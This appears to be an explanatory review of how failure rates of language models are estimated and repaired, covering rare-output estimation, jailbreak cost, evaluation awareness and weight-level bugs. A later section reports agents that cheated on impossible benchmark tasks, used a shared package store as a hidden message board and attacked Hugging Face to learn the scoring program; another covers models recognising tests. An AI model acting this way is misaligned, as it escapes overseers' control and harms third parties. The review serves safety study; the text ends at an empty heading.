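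Assessors can rarely defend one exact prior, so HIP-LLM uses a range of priors and reports the highest and lowest results. Suppose a model fails 3 of 10 tests, and the assessor's earlier beliefs are equivalent to one to three imaginary failures and one to three imaginary successes. The estimated failure rate is then between 29% (4/14) and 43% (6/14). After 300 failures in 1,000 tests, the same priors give a range of 30.0% to 30.2%.

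Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o, on two coding benchmarks and two of reading comprehension. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions from high school exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The researchers then recalculated both models' reliability in reading for three different mixes of the two kinds of question. Their results are ranges of curves, but weighted averages of the scores show the effect:

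| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o, next answer right | GPT-4o, next ten all right | Sonnet 4.5, next answer right | Sonnet 4.5, next ten all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 26% | 89% | 33% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 4% | 87% | 25% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 85% | 19% |

GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 are almost equally reliable when most of the questions are yes-or-no, but GPT-4o fails more than twice as often as Sonnet 4.5 when most are exam questions. Only the mix of questions differs between the two cases. Someone who chose between the models by average score would be relying on a mix that may not match any real user's questions.

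None of these mixes came from real users. The middle one reflects the sizes of the two datasets. The score of 55.2% may also be a mistake. It is by far the lowest of the four models' scores on RACE-H, yet GPT-4o comes second in the paper's description of its curves for that test. If the score is wrong, GPT-4o's failure rate depends less on the mix than the table suggests, but the reasoning still holds for any model with uneven abilities.

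HIP-LLM was not clearly more accurate than a simpler method in a simulation with a known true success rate of 58.6%. With the correct mix of uses and 100 to 1,000 tests per subdomain, a standard calculation that treated each subdomain separately was off by 0.8 percentage points, while HIP-LLM was off by 0.4 to 1.2 points, depending on the prior. HIP-LLM's advantage is that it shows how much the estimate depends on the assessor's beliefs.

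For very low failure rates, prior beliefs have to be very strong to save many tests. A prior worth a million trials without a failure would cut the number of tests needed to show a rate of one in a million from three million to two million. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a prior worth 30 to 100 observations to illustrate how an assessor might express moderate confidence. To justify a much stronger prior, an assessor would need a lot of evidence from elsewhere, such as the long record of a nearly identical system.

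### Looking inside the network

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate probabilities too small for ordinary testing to measure. They estimated how often a small language model would choose one particular word fragment as the most likely continuation of a random input. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish word fragments in random order. The models had only one, two or four layers, so Wu and Hilton could find the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. They chose target fragments with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so few that ordinary sampling would almost always find nothing.

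One family of methods, importance sampling, makes the rare event more common in testing, then corrects the estimate. Suppose one input in a million produces the target. If testers can find a distribution in which each of these inputs is 10,000 times as common, about one test in a hundred will succeed. They divide the success rate by 10,000 to estimate the rate in use. In general, they give each success a weight of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p* is the input's probability in use and *q* is its probability in the test. Wu and Hilton found a suitable *q* using gradients, which indicate how changing each word fragment in the input would affect the target's score.

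The other family, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find an input that produces the target. These models reduce each input to a list of 512 numbers just before producing an output. Wu and Hilton recorded these lists for a sample of inputs, split each list into two uncorrelated parts, and paired every first part with every second part. From 65,536 runs, this gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial lists, and the estimate is the proportion of them that would produce the target. A simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and estimated how often the gap would close.

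Both families did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling tended to do better than activation extrapolation. Wu and Hilton measured errors with a formula based on the ratio of the true probability *p* to the estimate *q*:

error = *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7, while one ten times too high has an error of 1.4. This suits safety work, where underestimates are usually worse. But the error is undefined when the estimate is zero, as many were, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a fitted curve.

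*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports problems with both approaches. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no input that works, so it estimates a probability of zero. It also requires the exact probability of every input, which nobody knows for inputs from real users. Extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events, because two parts of a list can be uncorrelated without being independent. The 2026 paper instead breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, if one input in ten reaches a certain score and one in ten of those reaches a higher score, six such steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million.

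Looking inside the network can therefore provide more evidence from a limited number of tests. But the 4.3 billion artificial lists are good evidence only if the two halves of each list vary independently, which is the kind of assumption Butler and Finelli objected to in voting programs. Wu and Hilton could check their results because their models were small enough to run billions of times. Nobody can run a large model enough times to check an estimated failure rate of one in a trillion requests.

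### From small samples to deployment

Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from a model's outputs. A query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one if someone repeats it often enough. Their method uses the probability of the harmful answer, which they call the query's elicitation probability. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger number of users will send queries with higher probabilities than any in the test.

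Jones and colleagues forecast the worst query among, say, 100,000 by measuring the elicitation probability of each of 1,000 test queries. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the proportion of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten scores and extend it to a proportion of 1 in 100,000.

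This means that the exponent of the worst query's elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−6, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The forecast is then 10^−4.5 for the worst in 10,000 and about 10^−3.4, or one in 2,400, for the worst in 100,000.

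Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared them with the result for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, most of the tests measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, not of useful instructions in general.

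| | Straight-line method | Log-normal curve fitted to all test queries |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. Some of these misses may concern probabilities too small to matter. But a developer who sees one forecast has no obvious way to tell whether it is badly wrong, and more than a third of the forecasts were too low. Jones and colleagues report better results for misuse forecasts with 900 test queries and 90,000 in deployment, where 86% were within a factor of ten.

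Forecasting only the worst query's risk can miss risk that adds up across many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also use their extrapolated probabilities to estimate this total risk.

The forecasts assume that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, and that users don't adapt their queries to the model's defences. They also cover only behaviour that somebody has thought to look for, so a forecast for chlorine gas doesn't help predict a kind of failure nobody has identified.

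### What is harder with language models

The formula for the probability of failure on demand stays the same for language models, but most of the quantities in it become harder to obtain. Xingyu Zhao, who worked on both the cell method and HIP-LLM, describes the difficulties and proposes a research programme to address them, which nobody has yet tested as a whole.

Few users would count an awkward phrase and seriously wrong advice as equal failures. Zhao imagines a company whose model handles billing disputes, and suggests that the company set a limit on the rate of failures above a stated severity. If the limit is 2.5% of conversations, and tests give an estimate of 1.8% with a 95% upper bound of 2.9%, the company should not accept the model, because the evidence does not rule out a rate above the limit.

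Judges also make mistakes. People disagree about answers, and language models that act as judges can favour longer answers or their own. Even a very good judge is not accurate enough to measure rare failures. Suppose a model fails once in a million answers, and a judge wrongly rejects one good answer in a hundred. Among a million answers, the judge will report about 10,000 failures, of which at most one is real. If the judge never rejects a good answer but misses half of the failures, then *n* tests with no reported failures give an upper bound on the failure rate of 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. The tests give no bound for a kind of failure that the judge always misses.

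Answers in the same conversation are not independent, because each becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose testers check 2,000 answers in 200 conversations of ten turns and find no failures. If the answers were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.15%. If the answers in each conversation are always all right or all wrong, the testers have only 200 independent trials, and the bound is 1.5%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues avoid this problem by starting a new session for every task, so their results don't cover long conversations or agents that build on their earlier work.

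The same request can also have many wordings. A calculator can be written to ignore spaces, so that "17+25" and "17 + 25" are the same input. Language models offer no such guarantee. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. The sum therefore needs a second layer:

probability of failure on demand = Σ *P*(*d*) · Σ *K*(*x*|*d*) · *F*(*x*)

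Here *d* is a request, such as a question about a late fee, and *K*(*x*|*d*) is the probability that a user making that request will word it as *x*. If a tenth of requests are about late fees, and the model mishandles 2% of those requests as customers word them, they add 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate. A tester who tries only one standard wording will conclude that they add either nothing or ten points. The 76-point difference is not enough to estimate how often users meet a bad format, because the experiment did not measure which formats people use.

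Finally, a measured failure rate applies to one version of the service, which includes the model's weights, standing instructions, filters and the documents it can look up. A company may change any of these without changing the others. Zhao suggests light monitoring between full assessments, with a new assessment after any important change. A company that updates its model every month would need another three million judged answers each month to keep claiming a failure rate below one in a million, unless it used software engineers' methods for carrying evidence from an old version to a new one. Even then, it would have to justify treating the new version as at least as reliable as the old one, although an update can make a model fail on requests it used to handle correctly.

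## What happens to failure rates when inputs are hostile or the model can recognise a test?

Even for a model that never changes, a failure rate is an average over the inputs that testers expect. The average is misleading if someone chooses inputs to cause failures, if the model behaves differently under test, or if many copies of it fail at once. Engineers met all three problems in written programs long before language models existed.

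### Attackers search for failures

Suppose a chatbot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering a prohibited request, independently each time someone tries. The chance that it answers at least once in 10,000 tries is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 − 1/*e* ≈ 63%

After 30,000 tries, an attacker has a 95% chance of getting the answer. At ten tries a minute, 10,000 tries take less than 17 hours, so the attacker will probably have the answer within a day.

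An attacker who can choose the input does much better than one who only repeats a request. They send only the input most likely to fail, so the failure rate that matters is the highest for any input rather than the average over ordinary use. The leap-year function, for example, fails every time an attacker enters 1900, however rarely other users look up that year. Similarly, an image network with a low error rate on ordinary photographs can get almost every adversarial example wrong. A system's protection against an attacker therefore depends on how hard it is to find an input that makes it fail.

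### Predicting security holes in code

Security holes in ordinary software, or vulnerabilities, are faults that let someone break a system's security rules. Vulnerability discovery models try to predict how many will come to light, using mathematics borrowed from reliability growth. In Alhazmi and Malaiya's logistic model, a program has *B* vulnerabilities in total, of which people have found *Ω* so far, and

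discovery rate = *A* · *Ω* · (*B* − *Ω*)

where *A* is a constant. Jelinski and Moranda's growth model has the same factor for the faults that remain. The extra *Ω* makes discovery speed up at first, then slow down as the vulnerabilities run out.

Nguyen and Massacci (2013), in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, fitted this curve to data from the first 30 months of the browser Firefox 3.0. With their rounded parameters, the curve gives about 71 vulnerabilities after a year and 173 after 30 months, then levels off at 183, which would leave only about ten to find after the 30 months.

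They tested eight models on 30 releases of four browsers and rejected two of the models outright. The logistic model did best from the 13th to the 36th month after release. In the first year, a straight line did best and predicted the next few months reasonably well. But a straight line never levels off, so it can't be used to estimate how many vulnerabilities a browser contains.

One of the rejected models, by Ross Anderson, is the closest to ordinary reliability growth. Its discovery rate falls in proportion to 1/*t*, like Bishop and Bloomfield's bound. In *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2012), Nguyen and Massacci had already found that the model fitted browser data badly, and suggested that people look harder for vulnerabilities than for ordinary bugs. But their data are monthly, and a month in which a thousand people search is not comparable to one in which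 ten do. A model based on hours of searching might fit better if people recorded those hours.

Even the number of known vulnerabilities depends on the source. Nguyen and Massacci describe a memory flaw in Firefox 13 that has one entry in Mozilla's security advisories, three in its bug tracker and three in the US national vulnerability database.

### How long AI safeguards hold out

Evaluators of AI safeguards often measure the attacker's effort directly. Their main concern is the universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing a model's safeguards that works for many different prohibited requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute's experts found one in every system they tested. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time experts needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. Once found, the jailbreaks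 still made the safeguards fail most of the time, succeeding 98% of the time on the first system and 89% on the second.

The fortyfold increase was measured on only two systems and only for requests about biological misuse, which companies guard against most heavily. The institute found jailbreaks much more easily for other kinds of request, and basic, widely known attacks still worked on some very recent systems.

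Developers have reported that some safeguards take longer to break. Anthropic protects some of its models with classifiers that screen the exchange between the user and the model. Anthropic says it offered rewards to anyone who could break an early version, and participants found one universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a newer version, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

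If universal jailbreaks were found at a constant average rate, 1,700 hours without one would put the 95% upper bound on that rate at 3/1,700 per hour, or about one per 570 hours of work. But that bound applies only to attackers with similar skills and tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems, so human hours may be a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes.

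In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI compares four leading models and reports that the estimated cost of reliably breaking their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Converting such a price into a probability of failure on demand would require knowing how many people would pay it.

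### Tests that a system can recognise

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. It used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned on the full pollution controls only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Testing more cars in the laboratory would have produced the same wrong figure, because the laboratory tests were no longer a sample of normal driving.

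Volkswagen's software behaved differently under test because someone wrote it to, and an inspector with the source code could have found the condition that triggered the change. A language model might behave differently under test without anyone having intended it. To do so, it needs some ability to tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Anthropic reported a rise in evaluation awareness from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it used different tests, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

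A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked models directly. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked a model up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange came from a benchmark or a live service. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1.

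The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In all three families of closed models, the newest did best. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic's models, from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's, and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's.

These scores measure what models can do when asked, so Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. The scores are also uncertain because the examples of real use came from public collections that may not resemble any company's traffic. Differences between the models that wrote the real conversations explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like those conversations seemed.

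A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it, but Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which a model's safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between tests and real use in all six open-weight models it examined. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model referred to being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

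### What recognition does to the test sizes

Suppose a model recognises a fraction *a* of its tests and never fails on those, but has a failure rate of *p* in real use. Each test then has only a (1 − *a*)*p* chance of revealing a failure. After *n* tests without a failure, the upper bound on *p* is

3 / ((1 − *a*) · *n*)

instead of 3/*n*. If the model recognises 80% of tests, 3,000 clean results are worth only 600, and the bound is 0.5% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test, no number of clean results gives a bound. Testers can't make the correction in practice, because they don't know *a* or how differently the model behaves on the tests it recognises.

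The failure rate measured in a test can also be higher than the rate in use. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave badly in a test because it has detected that its actions have no real consequences.

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by driving its cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. OpenAI researchers have tried something similar with language models. They took real conversations, deleted the last answer and had a new model write it, so the test consisted mostly of real use. But Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected how much such conversations looked like tests, even after they had replaced the last nine messages.

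Realistic tests are harder to build for agents because they can examine their surroundings. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described an agent it had placed in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it.

### Copies that fail together

Daniels and Tudor's imaginary program that mishandles 29 February fails on one day in 1,461. If a company runs 1,000 copies, none fails for four years, and then all 1,000 fail on the same day. The average is about 0.7 failures a day, the same as if the copies failed independently. A backup copy would not help. Ariane 5 carried a backup for the unit that tracked its motion, but both units ran the same software and shut down almost together for the same reason.

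Copies of a neural network have the same weights, and therefore the same tendencies. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of copies at once as agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

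About 1,200 agents discovered that they could use a shared store of software packages as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about cheating. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to try to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they very rarely stopped because of it.

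An analyst could not have predicted this from an average over all the agents. OpenAI did not publish the exact number of agents it launched, but if it was 20,000, then 3.5% of them attacked Hugging Face. Treating 3.5% as each agent's independent chance of joining, the analyst would have expected about 19 of the 533 to join, give or take four, but at least 480 did.

Identical weights are only part of the explanation. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, but they also had similar tasks and sent each other requests. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. The agents classified 97 as interested in the scoring program and 25 as having followed an assignment or a division of labour.

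The other 5% of the attackers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 10% of the agents on the message board. On these rounded figures, about 30% of the Sol agents there joined the attack, compared with about 60% of the internal model's agents. The choice of model seems to have mattered, although the two groups may have had different starting times and budgets. METR's account is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to agents running Sol, one of the two models involved.

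### Why the probabilities don't multiply

A company might reason that if an agent misses a dangerous error once in 1,000 cases, and a second agent checks its work, both will miss the error only once in a million. Suppose, though, that a tenth of each agent's misses come from a weakness they share. The proportion of errors that both miss is then

0.1 × 1/1,000 + (0.9 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 1/9,900

or about 100 times the company's figure. Adding a third agent with the same weakness barely helps, because the shared misses alone come to one in 10,000.

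Butler and Finelli made the same objection to programs that vote, even though different people had written those programs. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents based on the same model strongly tended to fail together, "invalidating naive multiplication of component reliabilities".

### Everyday harm and outside controls

The average failure rate still determines the expected number of failures, whether or not they happen together. If a billing assistant gets one refund in 1,000 wrong, it will make about 1,000 mistakes per million refunds on average, and few customers are trying to cause one. Most everyday harm is of this kind. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI reported misaligned behaviour in about 0.25% of real coding tasks for GPT-5.6, or 2,500 cases per million. That rate helps in planning how many people to employ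 to check the model's work, though it doesn't show how serious the cases were. Correlation between failures matters most when 1,000 failures at once do much more than 1,000 times the damage of one.

Developers can also reduce harm without changing the model. If a monitor stops 95% of failures before they do damage, the rate of harm falls twentyfold while the model's failure rate stays the same. The drawbacks of such monitoring have been shrinking. Anthropic's earlier classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham et al. report that the newer system refuses only 0.05% of real traffic and needs far less computing. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that screen for cyberattacks to test the agents' abilities. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions,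 but did not investigate this.

Limiting an agent's access doesn't require anyone to recognise a bad action. Pan and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's authority as if it were an untrusted account, with permissions it can't waive. Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by locking the remaining agents out of its systems, although many had stopped the day before for reasons METR could not determine.

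These controls can fail too. A monitor based on a model similar to the one it watches may share that model's weaknesses, and METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose records it was reviewing. Permissions do not depend on a model's judgement, but ordinary software has to enforce them. The agents exchanged messages through ordinary software, a package store that, as METR understands it, was not designed to keep users apart.

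## Do behavioural bugs have a place in the weights, and can they be repaired there?

If a package store lets agents pass messages to each other, engineers can find and change the lines of code responsible. A network that makes the same mistake as the leap-year function has no faulty line, but the mistake might still depend on a few weights that engineers could find and change. Finding those weights and repairing them are separate problems.

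### Glitch tokens

The glitch token is the clearest case of a behavioural bug with a specific location in the weights. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or word fragments, and a table of weights holds one row, called an input vector, for each token in the model's vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on a different, larger one. If a string is common in the first collection but almost absent from the second, it gets a row that training hardly adjusts. The best-known example, "SolidGoldMagikarp", was a Reddit username. When a model reads such a token, its input is a nearly meaningless list of numbers, and it may reply with garbled or unrelated text.

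Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found these tokens by examining the weights. In many models, the row for an untrained token stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero, so they ranked tokens by the size of their rows. In models that use one table for both input and output, they instead compared each row with the rows of tokens known to be unused. They then tested the most suspicious 2% with prompts that should make a model repeat the token, and confirmed a token as faulty if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. For OLMo, they also tested almost the whole vocabulary, which confirmed 191 faulty tokens, compared with 175 from the top 2% alone.

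They also found that the likely cause was a mismatch between the data used to build the vocabulary and the data used to train the model. GPT-NeoX 20B has a vocabulary built from its own training data, and only 10 of its 993 suspicious tokens were faulty. OLMo uses the same vocabulary with different training data, and had more than 170 faulty tokens. In most models, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was faulty. Engineers can therefore count these faults, locate each one in the weights, and explain how it got there, much as they can with faults in code.

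Repairing that row is less successful. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared four repairs on ten models. They counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. This definition is much broader than Land and Bartolo's and covers 12% to 20% of each vocabulary, so the two studies' rates are not comparable.

| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed, on average |
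|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | activity inside the network as it runs | 25% |
| GlitchEdit | the token's input vector | 58% |
| GlitchCleaner | a small set of extra weights | 71% |
| GlitchPatch | the input, by spelling the same text with other tokens | 85% |

The most successful method, GlitchPatch, leaves the faulty row unchanged and stops the model from reading it, which a programmer would call a workaround. Tang and colleagues developed GlitchPatch themselves, and it succeeds less often outside the three tests. On practical tasks such as copying a string or completing a name in code, it raised accuracy on text with glitch tokens from 45% to 68%.

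They also tried a simpler workaround, but it did more harm than good. The program that divides text into tokens builds long tokens by joining shorter ones according to fixed rules. Deleting the rule that produces a glitch token forces the model to read its parts instead. In Llama-3.1-8B, this fixed 37% of the 22,026 glitch tokens (about 8,100) but broke nearly 10% of the 106,230 normal tokens (about 10,300). In another model, the normal token "Infrastructure" was built from the glitch token "rastructure", so deleting the rule for "rastructure" also broke "Infrastructure".

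### Super weights

A single weight can matter even more than a row of them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting one particular weight to zero in Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights, left the model unable to write sensible text. For comparison, they kept that weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights. The table below gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

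| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| One super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.1 |

The super weight amplifies a signal early in the network into an extremely large one, which then passes through the later layers almost unchanged. Removing the weight makes very common words more likely and meaningful ones less likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model assigned "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model ranked "the" first. When Yu and colleagues restored the large signal but not the weight, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the loss of the signal explains only part of the damage.

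They found between one and six super weights in each model they listed. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a similar concentration in models made of many sub-networks, called experts, where a very small number of experts are pivotal.

But a super weight is a weight the model can't do without, like a line of code that the rest of a program depends on, rather than a fault. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested whether such weights are also good places to make improvements. They first confirmed that removing Yu and colleagues' super weights ruined all five models they tried. Removing the two largest weights from five other models had no effect. However, Yu and colleagues found super weights by looking for extreme signals, not by size, so those five models may have super weights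 too.

Subramanian and colleagues then trained only some of OLMo-1B's weights on school science questions. The original model answered 61% correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing.

| Weights that training could change | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 4,096 "super weights" | 26% |
| 4,096 random weights in the same kind of layer | 64% |
| Whole layers, in a coordinated way | 67% |

They attribute the failure to changing super weights in isolation. But they seem to have chosen the 4,096 weights by size, which their own pruning test had shown to be an unreliable way to find super weights, and they ran the comparison with random weights only once. The experiment does show that weights can be very important, or at least very large, without being a good place for a repair.

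### Tracing errors to features

Most behavioural bugs are less mechanical than a neglected row of weights. A model may confidently credit a researcher with a paper they didn't write. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced an error of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku to particular features, the patterns of activity described earlier. Features associated with being unable to answer are active by default, but other features suppress them when the model recognises a name. The model recognised Andrej Karpathy's name, which seems to have suppressed its default refusal even though it didn't know which papers he had written. It then credited him with a famous paper by other people.

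To test the explanation, the researchers asked the model about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. The model normally replied that it didn't know who he was. When they artificially activated the features for a known answer, it answered that he played chess.

This is good evidence about the cause of one error, but it locates the error in the network's activity, not its weights. A great many weights contribute to each feature. The researchers also studied a simplified copy of the model, and reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

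Other researchers have borrowed a debugging method from software engineering. A debugger can rank the lines of a program by how often they run in failing tests compared with passing ones. One such ranking, Tarantula, gives each line a suspiciousness of

*f* / (*f* + *g*)

where *f* is the proportion of failing tests that run the line and *g* is the proportion of passing tests that do. Hashemifar and colleagues apply the ranking to neurons, the individual units of a network. A neuron that is active in 80% of failures and 20% of successes scores 0.8. They then link suspicious neurons in successive layers into paths, and alter images to activate those paths. They report a fault detection rate of 96.75% with this method, compared with 89.90% for an earlier one that treats neurons separately. This suggests that the paths help to produce failures, but a repair would have to stop the failures without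 spoiling the correct answers that use the same neurons. Most of their tests also used small images.

Developers may not find a single cause of misbehaviour even when they know the model well and have a serious reason to look. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause when it assessed its models' misbehaviour in the cybersecurity incidents of 2026. It found that one contributor, biased reasoning, had decreased across successive models, and it suspected that newer training environments were responsible for the decrease.

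### Many features in the same weights

Causes are hard to isolate partly because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has numbers to store them in. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrates this in very small trained networks. A network that has to pass five features through two numbers can give each feature its own direction on a plane, 72 degrees from the next. The features interfere slightly, but if they rarely occur together, the network can usually recover the one that is present.

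Suppose an engineer decides that one of the five features is harmful and erases its direction. Every other feature loses the part of itself that lies along that direction. A feature at an angle *θ* to the erased one keeps a fraction

1 − cos²*θ*

of its strength. The two neighbours, at 72 degrees, keep about 90%. The other two, at 144 degrees, keep only about 35%. Real networks have thousands of dimensions, so any two features usually overlap far less than this, but they also have many more features to disturb.

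Earlier work on neural network hardware suggests the same. In *Fault Simulation of a Wafer-Scale Integrated Neural Network*, May and Hammerstrom (1988) planned to build networks directly into silicon, where manufacturing defects were unavoidable. They took it as known that networks degrade gracefully, because many units share each task and losing one doesn't eliminate a whole function. They also warned that defects interact in larger networks, and wrote a simulator because the combined effects were too hard to calculate. In their design, several units could share one processor, so a single defect could disable all of them.

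May and Hammerstrom studied damaged hardware, not learned mistakes. But if removing thousands of weights barely changes a network, as Yu and colleagues found with Llama-7B, few of those weights can be solely responsible for any behaviour, good or bad. Super weights are an exception. Glitch tokens are another, because each token has its own row in the embedding matrix.

### Editing a fact

Model editing tries to change one thing a network has learned without retraining it. A well-known early method is ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Suppose an engineer wants a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. (Researchers often test editing with false facts, because the model can't already know them.) ROME works in four steps:

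1. Find where the model retrieves the fact. Run the model normally on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", then again with random noise added to the words "Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answers "Paris". Repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original activity at one place. The places where this brings back "Paris" are the likely location. Meng and colleagues found that they were mostly in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.
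2. Record the list of numbers that represents the Eiffel Tower at that point. This list, *k*, is the key. ROME averages it over several different openings to the sentence.
3. Search for a list *v*, the value, that would make the model answer "Rome" if the layer produced it in response to the key.
4. Change the layer's table of weights, *W*, so that it turns *k* into *v*.

In a simplified form, the last step is

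new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) · *k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

where *k*ᵀ*k* is the key multiplied by itself, entry by entry, and added up. Applying the new table to *k* gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which is *v*, as intended. For any other key *j*, the output changes by

(*v* − *Wk*) · (*k*ᵀ*j*) / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

The side effect on another subject therefore depends on how much its key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's. If the overlap is 10%, that subject gets 10% of the change. The full version of ROME adds a correction, based on a large sample of text, that reduces the effect on common keys.

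In GPT-2 XL, the table has 1,600 × 6,400 entries, so an edit to one fact can alter about ten million weights, most of them very slightly. The edits still worked well in the original tests. The model always preferred the new answer when asked in the original wording, and 96% of the time when the question was reworded. It preferred the correct answer about similar subjects 75% of the time, down from 78% before editing.

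The success of these edits seemed to confirm that the first step had found where the model stores facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by tracing facts in the model GPT-J and editing them at different layers. They found that knowing where a fact appeared to be stored was almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit. The choice of layer mattered a lot, but the best layers tended to be the same whichever fact they edited. An engineer could therefore skip the tracing and always edit a layer that usually works. In code, that would be like fixing any bug by changing the same part of the program.

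### What else an edit changes

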